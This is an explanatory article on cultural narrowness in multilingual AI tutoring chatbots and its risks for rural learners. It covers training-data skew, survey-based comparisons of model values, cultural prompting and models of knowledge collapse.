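# Cultural narrowness in multilingual AI tutoring chatbots and its risks for rural learners

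## What a tutoring chatbot is and what it means for one to be culturally narrow

A tutoring chatbot is a conversational program that uses a large language model to explain material to learners, ask them questions and give them feedback. Large language models, which also underlie products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, generate text from patterns learned from very large amounts of writing. Companies and charities now offer these tutors in many countries, including to pupils in villages with few qualified teachers. A tutoring chatbot is culturally narrow if it tends to draw its examples, facts, values or viewpoints from only a few cultures, whatever the learner's own culture.

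A pupil in a Nepali village might ask a chatbot about the monsoon and get an explanation based on Atlantic hurricanes. The pupil might then ask for help with percentages and get a problem about prices in US dollars. Both answers may be correct, but the pupil has to make sense of an unfamiliar storm and currency before reaching the idea the example was meant to make easier. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (Acharya, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) includes the illustration from which this exchange is adapted. It also reports a test on Nepal's school curriculum that found real answers with dollars and with snow in tropical settings.

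### How developers build a tutoring chatbot

Developers start with pretraining, in which they run a model over an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model until it predicts each next word well. The model learns grammar and facts this way, along with associations about what an ordinary breakfast, school or storm is like. Because English and a few rich countries are overrepresented in the text, pretraining is the most likely source of a model's default culture, meaning the culture it assumes when a question doesn't specify one.

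A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Some examples pair instructions with good responses. Others record which of two answers people, or another model, preferred, and training makes the model more likely to produce the preferred kind. Fine-tuning introduces culture through whoever writes the examples and judges the answers.

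Cultural content can also drop out of the data used in later stages of training. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used an automatic tagger to look for cultural content in public training datasets. They found it in about 65% of the samples from a pretraining dataset, 12% from a dataset of instructions, 18% from one of preferences and under 1% from one used to train reasoning, which consists mostly of mathematics. These figures are rough because one dataset stands for each stage, the tagger read only the prompts in the later datasets, and the makers of closed models do not publish their training data. The figures also do not show how much cultural knowledge a model loses in later training, a question Sahu and colleagues leave open.

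*MathTutorBench* (2025), a test of teaching ability, lists three ways to turn a language model into a tutor. Most developers write detailed instructions that describe good teaching. Some fine-tune the model on tutoring conversations, many of them synthetic, and some train it on preferences about teaching. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) explains, for instance, that Google's LearnLM had examples of teaching in its later training so that others could specify the teaching behaviour they wanted. A pupil who types homework into an ordinary chatbot gets whatever help the general-purpose model gives by default.

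The organisation that runs a chatbot, its operator, can also steer it with a system prompt, a set of instructions that accompanies every conversation and that the learner does not normally see. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), ChatGPT's study mode began as the ordinary product plus instructions that the company had written with teachers and other specialists. These told the model to ask guiding questions and manage how much a student has to take in at once. OpenAI built study mode with college students in mind. Culture also shapes a chatbot through its operator's idea of the typical learner, which a twelve-year-old in a village school may not fit.

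Adesua, a science tutor on WhatsApp for secondary pupils in West Africa, has a much more local design. Boateng, Atompoya and colleagues (2026), in *Adesua*, describe a system prompt that tells GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to answer for Ghanaian pupils in junior or senior high school. Adesua also relies on retrieval, which means fetching passages from a chosen collection and giving them to the model before it answers. The steps are as follows:

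1. Software turns the pupil's question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It compares that list with stored lists for textbook passages and for past questions from the national examination that the pupil will sit, and discards any match that scores below 0.6 for similarity.
3. It puts up to three textbook excerpts and five examination questions, with their answers, into the prompt beside the pupil's question.
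4. GPT-4 writes a reply, under orders to rely on the supplied material.

The collection holds 33 years of junior and 28 years of senior examinations, so it gives the model much of what pupils in the region must learn. But retrieval can supply only the local material in the collection. If the retrieved passages do not cover a question, the prompt directs GPT-4 to give an explanation suited to the pupil's level, which must come from the model's training. GPT-4 also drafted the answers to the examination questions. An expert checked every draft and corrected the wrong ones, but this check would not necessarily have removed foreign examples from answers that were otherwise correct.

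Many rural learners cannot read a long answer in English or have no smartphone, so some operators add translation or speech. *Viamo launches offline AI assistant for basic phones* (Okeke, 2025) describes a typical process. A caller dials a local number and speaks, software converts the speech to text, a language model produces a reply using the text and selected material about the country, and the caller hears the reply in a synthetic voice. Each conversion can lose meaning. Speech recognition may misidentify words spoken in an unfamiliar accent, and translation may replace a local word with the nearest foreign one.

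The Ugandan organisation Yiya built a tutor of this sort, AirVoice, around its own science and technology curriculum and gave it local accents. Yiya had already begun translating its courses into Leb-lango because many of its learners struggled with English. In a pilot with 100 students, it rated 76% of the interactions as very accurate, meaning roughly that the system understood the learner and replied appropriately, and 11% as not accurate, meaning that it failed to. Team4Tech, which supports the project, reports these ratings in its case study *AI Use Cases* (2025). They do not cover which examples the tutor chose. Adesua's developers list speech and local languages as future work.

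The last step is delivery, by app, messaging service or basic phone. The method and setting probably affect what a learner hears. Adesua caps its replies at 4,096 characters to suit WhatsApp, and a spoken answer has to be shorter still, which leaves less room for a second example or a rival view. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone in which pupils worked in pairs on tablets or desktop computers, and a teacher opened each lesson and led a discussion afterwards. A teacher who knows the district can replace an example about a hurricane with one about a monsoon, but a learner alone on a phone call has no one to do this.

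### Language, knowledge, values and viewpoints

People may mean different things when they call a chatbot "multilingual" or "Western". One is competence in the language, such as whether the chatbot understands a question in Hindi and replies in correct, natural Hindi. Another is knowledge of the place. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) gives the example of asking where in Singapore the Merlion, a well-known statue, is located. The same paper contrasts such facts with a third meaning, the values a model expresses, for example when it answers a survey question about whether men make better business executives than women. A fourth is the range of viewpoints, or how many different claims or positions a learner would meet by asking about a subject repeatedly or in different ways.

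A chatbot can do well on one of these and badly on another. The clearest case of a local language with foreign assumptions comes from India, where several developers have adapted models to Hindi and other Indian languages. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six of these models with Indian and American survey respondents. On a standard map of national values, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any of the six models was. Asking the models opinion questions in Hindi shifted their answers only slightly.

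Conversely, a model can hold a fact about a place but fail to produce it in the language spoken there. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in seven languages with multiple-choice questions about nine countries. GPT-4 identified the locations of monuments correctly 96% of the time in English and 88% in Hindi, and the birth years of national leaders 62% and 47% of the time. These are averages over all nine countries, but the gap often appeared within a single country too, so models could answer questions about India more accurately in English than in Hindi. Machine translation of the questions may explain some of the gap, although language experts rated the Hindi versions 4.57 out of 5. The models are also now old. Some of them scored higher on India, China and Japan than on Germany or Spain, which is hard to explain by Western bias alone.

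A model that is better at a language does not reliably match the values of that language's speakers more closely. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, found that language skill and value match rose together in Google's Gemma models but not in successive OpenAI models. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) concludes from a wider set of studies that ability in many languages is necessary but not sufficient for cultural competence.

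Range is the easiest of the four to overlook because no single answer reveals it. Agarwal and colleagues' study included a survey question on whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Among Indian respondents, 30% chose "very good", 23% "somewhat good", 11% "somewhat bad" and 17% "very bad", and the rest refused to answer. Among Americans, 63% chose "very bad". Sarvam-M, a model made for Hindi and nine other Indian languages, put 98% of its probability on "very bad" when asked in English. Its answers leaned the same way as the Americans' but were far more uniform. The model had to choose among fixed options, however, and might well lay out several positions in an open conversation.

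Matching a country's values and offering a range of views are therefore separate aims, and they can conflict. A chatbot that always gave the most common Indian answer to that question would leave out the 70% of respondents who did not choose it. A chatbot can also be narrow by presenting a whole subject from a single perspective. In *Aligning AI with Culture*, published in Communications of the ACM, Fabro Steibel, who directs a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, suggests that someone in Senegal is likely to get content from a major model through the French language and colonial history. This is an expert's impression rather than a measurement, but a test of facts could miss the problem he describes, because every statement in such an account might be true.

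### What "rural" means in the research

Most comparisons of this kind treat a country as having one culture, so they are a poor guide to the culture of a village. Studies that single out rural learners define "rural" in different ways. The US Census Bureau counts everything outside an urban area as rural, and since 2020 an urban area has needed at least 2,000 housing units or 5,000 people. The National Center for Education Statistics, the federal agency for school data, classifies rural areas by their distance from urban ones, using older Census categories. Its "remote" class lies more than 25 miles from an urbanised area of at least 50,000 people and more than 10 miles from any smaller urban cluster. Michel, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Amplifying Rural Educators' Perspectives*, call the term "rural" ill defined. In their study of 31 high school educators in three US states, they gave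 most weight to how the educators described their own communities.

Other studies identify their learners by school and district. The Sierra Leone trial, for example, took place in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District. In some research, "rural" is only a word in a prompt. *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses a profile audit, a test that gives a model the same task with different invented learners and compares the answers. Its Indian profiles describe learners from a metro, a "Tier-2" city or a rural area. Such a test measures how a model responds to the label and involves no real rural learners.

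The same audit helps separate rural location from factors that often accompany it, because Gupta and colleagues varied income and medium of instruction (the language in which a school teaches) independently of location. An invented pupil could be rural, rich and at an English-medium school, or poor and at a Hindi-medium school in a big city. Western countries have rural learners too. About 10 million American pupils, nearly a fifth of those in public schools, attend rural schools. Michel and colleagues use the term "urbannormativity" for the habit of treating city life as normal and country life as a departure from it. A tutor whose word problems always involved underground trains and shopping centres could be narrow for a child in rural Maine, even though much of its training text was written in the child's language by other Americans.

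Not all rural learners speak a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text or speech to train on, however many people speak it. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers that used the term and found limited agreement on what qualifies. A farmer's child in Maine speaks English, the best-resourced language, and many speakers of low-resource languages live in cities. For many of the Ugandan learners whom Yiya serves, however, remoteness, poor internet access and difficulty with English occur together, so it would be hard to tell from a study of them alone which of the three caused a bad answer.

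### The kinds of evidence

Theoretical work on training data can explain why narrowness would arise, but not how much of it learners encounter. Survey comparisons measure expressed values, usually by country, by comparing a model's answers to opinion-poll questions with those of national samples. Output tests count the places, groups and claims in a model's answers, and tutoring tests grade its explanations against a school curriculum. Profile audits can establish that a word such as "rural" changes an answer, but not whether the change harms anyone. Measuring effects on people requires experiments, such as the one in which Agarwal and colleagues had 115 Indian participants write short texts with or without a model's suggestions. School studies are closest to ordinary use, but they tend to measure marks. Google and Fab AI, for example, tested mathematics, and mathematics scores don't show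 whether pupils encountered more or fewer viewpoints. Tests of remedies compare a chatbot's answers with and without a change such as cultural prompting, which means instructing the model to answer from a particular country or culture. Results from all these methods are specific to the model tested, and developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies, including GPT-4o.

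## How narrow training data could limit what a rural learner hears

The argument that a chatbot trained mostly on Western text will teach rural learners Western ideas depends on five claims, though people often state it as one. Each claim could be false even if the ones before it are true.

1. The training text over-represents some languages and places. For this to matter, the missing text must contain things that the plentiful text lacks.
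2. The model reproduces this skew or sharpens it. Its answers must roughly follow the proportions in the text, or exaggerate them, even after fine-tuning.
3. The tutor passes the skew on. The operator's instructions, any retrieved textbook passages and any teacher in the room must fail to correct it.
4. The learner has few other sources, yet uses the chatbot often enough for it to make a difference.
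5. The learner's views shift, or the learner's sense of what counts as knowledge does.

Someone who gives each of the five claims an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all five together only about a 33% chance. Some harm can occur if only the first three are true, such as a Nepali pupil getting a percentage problem in dollars. The more serious charge, that chatbots narrow what rural people know or think, requires all five to be true.

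### What the training text contains

About 19% of the world's people speak English. According to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, English accounted for 45% of the web addresses in Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web that many developers use for pretraining, as of July 2025. It also accounted for 56% of the open datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and for nearly 98% of scientific papers. More people speak Hindi than Spanish, but Spanish had 4.2% of the web addresses and Hindi had too few for the World Bank to list it separately. English still had nearly half of all web addresses in August 2026, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*

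These shares depend heavily on the method of counting. OBDILCI, a research group that tracks languages online, puts English at only 20% of web pages, Chinese at 19% and Hindi at almost 4%. Hindi's share of pages is still about half its share of the world's speakers, and on the million most visited sites it is below 1%. English accounts for about 21% of YouTube videos. Hindi accounts for 7.6%, which matches its share of speakers, so the imbalance is partly in what people write down.

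Fine-tuning data come from even fewer places. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) traced the origins of about 3,700 public text datasets that developers use after pretraining. Datasets created by organisations in North America and Europe held 93% of the text, while those from African and South American organisations together held less than 0.2%. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (every country contributes equally) to 1 (one country contributes everything), was 0.92. Although the collection gained more countries and languages every year, this concentration had not changed significantly since 2013.

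The audit assigned each dataset to the country where its creator has its headquarters. A Swahili dataset that a Californian laboratory paid Kenyans to write would therefore count as American, so the 93% is a better measure of who selected and packaged the text than of who wrote it. The figure also excludes the private datasets behind the best-known chatbots.

Adding text in a language to training data does not necessarily add text written by its speakers. Fortune (2025) describes research at Georgia Tech in which models trained on Arabic text still showed Western assumptions, such as mentioning alcoholic drinks in Islamic religious settings. Much of that Arabic text had been machine-translated from English. In *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world*, Peters, Espinoza and colleagues (2026) write that the text available on an under-represented group is often about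 its members rather than by them. This probably affects rural people in every language, since journalists, officials and researchers who live in cities write much of what appears about villages.

English varies from place to place, and a model may fit some English speakers better than others. Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) tested this in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, using English-language tweets from the areas around 927 airports in 130 countries. They sorted the tweets into about 86,000 bundles, each with one tweet for each of the same 250 common words, so that differences in topic would not obscure differences between places. They then measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. A model that fitted all English speakers equally well would have about the same perplexity everywhere.

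The models predicted tweets from the United States and Britain best and tweets from South and Southeast Asia worst. This pattern was almost the same in larger and smaller models, and largely the same in two model families with different training data. Wealth and native English do not fully explain the results, because one of the models predicted tweets from Argentina and Mongolia better than tweets from Australia. Results also varied far more between cities in India than between cities in Britain.

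Dunn and colleagues used OPT and BLOOM models with at most about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are tiny and old by current standards. Perplexity also can't distinguish unfamiliar grammar from unfamiliar place names. And because every tweet came from within 25 kilometres of an airport, the study contains little about villages. The fit is probably worse for rural speakers, if anything, but nobody has shown that with this method.

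### How a model can sharpen the skew

Suppose that 90% of the texts on some subject express view A and 10% express view B. A model that reproduced these proportions would give view B in one answer out of ten, on average. A learner who received ten separate answers would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of seeing view B at least once.

Suppose something in the model's training or settings favours likely answers. A simple way to represent this is to square both probabilities, which gives 0.81 and 0.01, and then divide each by their sum so they add up to one again. View B's probability falls to 0.01 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.2%. The learner's chance of meeting it in ten answers falls to about 12%, and they would have to ask 86 times to bring that chance back to 65%.

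| How the model chooses | B in one answer | B at least once in 10 answers | B at least once in 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the texts | 10% | 65% | 96% |
| With the probabilities squared | 1.2% | 12% | 31% |
| Always the likelier view | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A class of thirty would get thirty answers if each pupil asked one question. With proportional answers, at least one pupil would almost certainly hear B and could tell the others, whereas with squared probabilities the most likely outcome is that no pupil would hear it.

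The example assumes that each answer contains one view. A chatbot could instead describe A and B side by side, so the learner would meet both at the first attempt. The squaring is also arbitrary, but real systems have mechanisms that work in the same direction. One is temperature, a setting that controls how a model picks each next word. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, explain that raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, which makes the output more varied. Lowering it does the opposite, and a temperature of 0.5 is equivalent to squaring the probabilities and rescaling them. But temperature applies to words, and its effect on whole viewpoints is harder to predict.

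Preference tuning, the part of fine-tuning that uses judgements about which of two answers is better, can also increase a skew. In the standard mathematical treatment, it multiplies the model's original odds of giving one answer over another by a factor that grows with the strength of the annotators' preference and shrinks with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If annotators chose A over B two times out of three and the penalty were set at 1, odds of 9 to 1 for A would become 18 to 1, and B would appear in about 5% of answers. Halving the penalty would make the odds 36 to 1 and leave B under 3%. A mild preference among annotators, perhaps only for what is familiar, can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. If the annotators preferred B, the same process would make B more common, so the effect depends a good deal on who they are and what their instructions are.

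Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, suggests that annotators may also favour simple, single answers over ones that cover several perspectives. A model asked what causes inflation might reply "monetary policy", which is defensible but leaves out other schools of economic thought. Peterson did not test this suggestion.

A third mechanism involves the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in many layers, and the middle layers represent meaning as long lists of numbers. Peterson cites 2024 work by Wendler and colleagues suggesting that models trained largely on English may use it as a kind of reference language in those layers, even when the question and answer are in another language. The model might then represent a Hindi question about breakfast using something closer to the English idea of breakfast. This is plausible, but English-like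 numbers in these layers do not prove that the answer will have American or British content.

Developers also train models on other models' output. In 2020, the public datasets that Longpre and colleagues traced contained less than 0.1% as much AI-written text as encyclopedia text. By 2024 they contained 10% as much, and OpenAI's models had written more of these datasets than any other company's. This could spread one company's default culture to other developers' tutors. Hodel and West simulated a closed loop by training small models on their own output for ten rounds. A single model trained on all the data was best at predicting the original text at first, but it deteriorated, and four models that had each started with a quarter of the data did better over the full ten rounds. The main experiments used Wikipedia text and models with about 125 million parameters, and they measured prediction,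 not culture, so they support the mechanism but don't show how strong it is in commercial products.

### Whether the skew reaches the learner

A tutoring chatbot's operator can intervene at several points between the training data and what the learner hears. Adesua's developers supply passages from local textbooks, and the teachers in the Sierra Leone trial led a discussion after each session. Changing the wording of a request can also affect the answer. Peterson asked four models, all since replaced, for philosophers' views on human well-being, and found that naming a region in the request made the philosophers' names appear more evenly. The evenness score rose from 0.55 to 0.86, where 1 would mean that every name came up equally often.

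The effect of narrow training data also depends on the school subject. A mathematics question such as 15% of 200 has one correct answer, so narrow data can limit only the tutor's examples and methods. In history, literature, health or farming, it can also limit which claims the tutor includes, and a pupil may not be able to tell that any are missing.

Evidence suggests that many rural learners have few other digital sources. The World Bank's *AI Is Ready—but Are Developing Countries?* (2026) reports that in parts of Sub-Saharan Africa more than two-thirds of rural schools lack consistent internet access and nearly a third lack reliable electricity. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) report in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* that a five-gigabyte mobile data package in low-income countries costs over 15% of the average person's total budget.

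But the same facts make these learners less likely to use a chatbot much. Mahler and colleagues also report that in May 2025 internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often, on average, as those in low-income countries. The argument applies best to learners who have regular access to a chatbot but not to a library, an open web connection or a range of teachers. Services on basic phones could make that group much larger, since a caller can reach the tutor without being able to look anything up elsewhere.

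A rural learner with few digital sources may still have many other sources. A farmer's child may learn about rain, soil and animal disease from relatives and neighbours who know far more about the district than can be found on any website. Radio, religious teachers and older pupils add other accounts. Such a child may have few sources besides the chatbot on photosynthesis, but many on when to plant.

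### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Peterson's 2025 paper in AI & Society mainly simulates what happens to a whole community when AI makes some knowledge easier to get than the rest. He defines knowledge collapse as the progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is available and worth looking for.

The model represents all knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people decide whether to learn something. They can pay full price for a random draw from the whole curve, pay less for a draw from AI, or do nothing. AI draws come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average. The community's public knowledge is a smoothed curve based on the last 100 draws, and people earn more when their draw moves that curve closer to the truth. They don't know in advance which draws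 will be valuable, but they gradually learn from earlier rounds. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and takes the existing public knowledge to be the full range, so public knowledge that starts narrow becomes narrower.

Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two curves are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 if AI was no cheaper than the alternative, 0.22 if it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 if it was 50% cheaper. The main published result is that a 20% discount leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount. Peterson gives 3.2 times for the 50% discount, but dividing his distances gives a little over four.

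These numbers depend on strong assumptions. In the default model, AI covers only knowledge within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which on an ordinary bell curve leaves out about 45% of what there is to know. When Peterson let AI cover everything within two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. The effect also shrank when people learned faster which source was more valuable. Without new generations, the tails became thinner, but the loss did not get worse over time.

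Peterson describes the curve as a metaphor, and it leaves out most of what matters in a village school. The model doesn't include languages, countries, teachers or textbooks, or people whose local knowledge is missing from the AI because nobody wrote it down. Most importantly, everyone in the model can draw from the full range of knowledge by paying more, an option that a learner with one textbook doesn't have.

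*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a more recent economic model that gives a different reason for concern. In the model, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what their community knows, and AI advice replaces some of that effort. Modestly accurate AI can leave people better off overall, according to MIT's summary of the work, but very accurate AI can do net harm because too few people maintain the shared stock of knowledge. This harm does not require narrow training data, so making a tutor more culturally varied would not necessarily prevent it.

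### When a learner's own knowledge does not count

A pupil might keep the same opinions but come to believe that real knowledge comes from the chatbot, not from people at home. Philosophers call this kind of harm epistemic injustice, a term Miranda Fricker developed in her 2007 book of that name. It means wronging someone as a knower. In one form, a listener gives a person's word too little credit because of prejudice. In another, a group has had little part in shaping its society's shared concepts, so the society lacks the ones the group needs to make sense of its own experience.

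In *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence*, Qadir and Khan (2026) argue that language models used in education can present Western approaches as universal, making students' own cultural knowledge marginal or invisible. For example, a pupil might tell an AI tutor how her grandmother judges when the rains are coming. The tutor might dismiss the method as superstition without asking how it works, or it might never mention that farmers have such methods. Either response could teach the pupil that people like her grandmother have nothing to contribute to the study of weather.

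Some local beliefs are wrong, and a tutor that avoids correcting a dangerous belief about snakebite or fever fails the pupil. Correcting a claim on the evidence is ordinary teaching, but it is unjust to take a claim less seriously because of who holds it or because it was never written down in English. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart, especially when nobody has tested the local method.

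Qadir and Khan's study can't show how often the harm occurs. They surveyed and observed 140 engineering undergraduates in Qatar during classroom activities with AI, but did not measure whether students came to value their own knowledge less. They suggest that students discuss a question together before consulting AI, so that they have already shared local knowledge when the answer arrives. That is much easier in a classroom than for a child alone with a phone. Experiments on whether AI changes people's opinions give more direct evidence about the last step of the chain, though few of them involve rural pupils.

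### Compared with what?

Without a chatbot, many rural learners would have no library or debate between experts to turn to, only one textbook, perhaps shared, and a teacher with a large class and little time. A national textbook usually presents one account of each topic, often from the capital, and can't answer a pupil who asks who disagrees, but a chatbot can. This is the strongest reply to the argument that narrow training data could limit what these learners hear, and it holds even if the chatbot has some bias.

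In the earlier example, if the textbook contains only view A, a pupil who relies on it has no chance of meeting view B. Even the chatbot with squared probabilities would have about a 12% chance of offering B at least once in ten answers, and a higher chance if the pupil asked for other views. The same chatbot, giving the same answers, looks narrow compared with a shelf of ten books, one of which contains view B.

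The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* takes a similar position on AI more generally. It presents AI as a way to relieve skill shortages in developing countries and cites learning gains from AI tutoring in several of them. In the United Nations' video *World Bank / World Development Report*, the report's director, Gaurav Nayyar, calls adopting available AI "a logical starting point, but not enough", because the data also have to reflect local conditions and languages. Learning gains do not show that pupils encounter a wider range of views, but pupils who read better can use more sources.

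The reply is weaker if the chatbot replaces something local. Suppose B, the view in 10% of the world's texts, is the one in the pupil's textbook. A pupil who uses the chatbot alongside the textbook gets both A and B, but one who uses it instead of the textbook almost never gets B. A ministry that buys chatbots so it can stop printing books or hiring teachers is therefore making a different choice from one that adds them to existing lessons, even if both use the same product.

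A chatbot's effect on the diversity of views also depends on whether one counts the views each learner hears or the views that survive across all learners. If 100 villages each have their own account of how to manage a local crop, and a chatbot offers all of them the same additional account, every learner hears two accounts instead of one, and the region has 101 in total. If people later stop passing on the local accounts, only the chatbot's account remains, both for each learner and for the region. The reply is right about the first stage, but Peterson's worry about new generations concerns the second. Whether a school sees the first or second stage depends on whether pupils keep hearing from the people around them, which can't be determined by testing the chatbot's answers alone.

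The right baseline for judging a chatbot depends on the decision being made. For a head teacher whose school has no science teacher, it is whatever the pupils would otherwise get, and a fairly narrow chatbot may be a clear improvement. For a developer, it is the chatbot the company could have built for a similar cost, with local textbooks in its collection and local teachers among its annotators. A chatbot can easily improve on what the pupils would otherwise get and still be worse than the one the company could have built.

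## Whose values the models express, judged against opinion surveys

If training data favour a few cultures, the opinions a model expresses should lean towards those cultures. Researchers have tested this mainly by giving models questions from opinion polls. Many of the questions come from the World Values Survey, an academic project that polls national samples in about 120 countries and territories on subjects such as religion, family and politics. Others come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Thousands of people have already answered these questions, so researchers can find the country whose answers are closest to the model's.

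### How the comparison works

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher chooses multiple-choice questions about values, such as whether men make better business executives than women.
2. The researcher puts each question to the model and finds how its answers are spread over the options. Some researchers read the probability that the model gives each option, some ask the same question many times and count the answers, and some ask the model to state percentages.
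3. For each country, the researcher calculates the share of respondents who chose each option.
4. The researcher scores how similar the two sets of shares are on each question and averages the scores over all the questions.

A common score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 1 when the two sets of shares are identical and 0 when they do not overlap at all. Suppose a model answers "agree" 90% of the time and "disagree" 10%, while a country's respondents split 50/50. The average of the two is 70/30. The next step is to measure how far each one is from that average, using logarithms to base 2:

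- Model: 0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.7) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.168
- Country: 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.7) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.126

The mean of these is 0.147, and its square root, 0.383, is the Jensen-Shannon distance. The similarity is therefore about 0.62.

This score ignores the direction of a difference, so a model that split 10/90 would also score 0.62 against this country. It ignores the order of the options, so "strongly agree" counts as no closer to "agree" than to "strongly disagree". It also depends on how much the members of a group agree with each other. A model that always chose one option would score 0.67 against a group that favoured that option by 80 to 20, but only 0.51 against a group that favoured it by 60 to 40, although the majority view is the same in both. This matters in practice because models often put nearly all their weight on one option.

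### The comparisons of 2023 and 2024

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) applied this score to GlobalOpinionQA, which they built from 2,203 Pew questions and 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested one model from Anthropic, where they worked. The model was trained mostly on English text, and most of the people who rated its answers during fine-tuning were North Americans. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

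On some questions the model was far more one-sided than any of these populations. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. Among respondents, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose that answer.

Durmus and colleagues then tried cultural prompting, asking the model how someone from each of six countries would respond. Its answers generally became most similar to those of the country named, but it sometimes overshot. The most common Russian view, held by 42%, was that sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, while about 31% said it is unacceptable. Without a country in the prompt, the model chose "unacceptable" 0.8% of the time. When asked to answer as a Russian, it chose "unacceptable" 74% of the time and "acceptable" 0.5% of the time.

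Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not have the same effect as asking in English how someone from a particular country would answer. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to those of Americans and Canadians than to those of Russians. In another case, 57% of Turkish respondents said the government should be able to stop people from publicly calling for violent protests. The model defended free speech when asked in Turkish, but chose the majority view when asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer.

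*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; final version in PNAS Nexus, 2024) compared the values expressed by five OpenAI models with those of 107 countries and territories. It used the Inglehart–Welzel map, which turns the answers to ten survey questions into a position on two axes. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and gender equality. The researchers told each model to answer as an average human being, and varied the wording of this instruction in ten ways for every model except GPT-3.

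All five models leaned towards self-expression values. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland on the map, 3.95 from Ghana and 4.10 from Jordan. Tao and colleagues then told the models, for each country in turn, to answer as an average person born and living there.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries for which naming helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80% |
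| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

Cultural prompting closed about a third of the average gap for GPT-4o, but it failed to narrow the gap, or widened it, for 29% of countries. For the three newest models, that share ranged from 19% to 29%. Results also varied widely by country. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, while its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Naming the country tended to help most where the default answers were furthest off, which is encouraging for learners outside the West. Taiwan was an exception, with GPT-4o's distance rising from 2.40 to 3.94.

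### What has changed in newer models

Cultural prompting appears to work much better now. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) gave the questions behind the same map to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and compared the answers with surveys from 40 countries. Without a country in the prompt, the models were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest survey position. Naming the country reduced this to between 0.15 and 0.24, closing 61% to 71% of the gap, compared with 35% for GPT-4o. Tao and colleagues used different units, so only these percentages are directly comparable.

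Some of this improvement probably comes from a change in the task. Tao and colleagues asked a model to answer as one average person, whereas Daryani and colleagues asked it to estimate how a whole population would split across the answer options. The second task tests the information a model has learned about a country more than the values it expresses when no country is mentioned.

The remaining errors do not simply follow the amount of digital text in a country's language. The models placed Iran most accurately (an average error of 0.09) and Thailand least accurately (0.40), and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst. Three of the four models still placed countries too far towards self-expression. The survey that best matched a model's placement of a country was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, depending on the model, and adding the year to the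 prompt made almost no difference. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, including Turkey and Brazil, the models typically reproduced only 45% to 68% of the movement.

Models may bunch countries together less than they used to. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reported that models placed all countries close together, near the middle of most scales. Daryani and colleagues checked all four models for this on both axes of the map and found significant bunching in three of the eight cases. The two studies used different scales, which may explain part of the difference.

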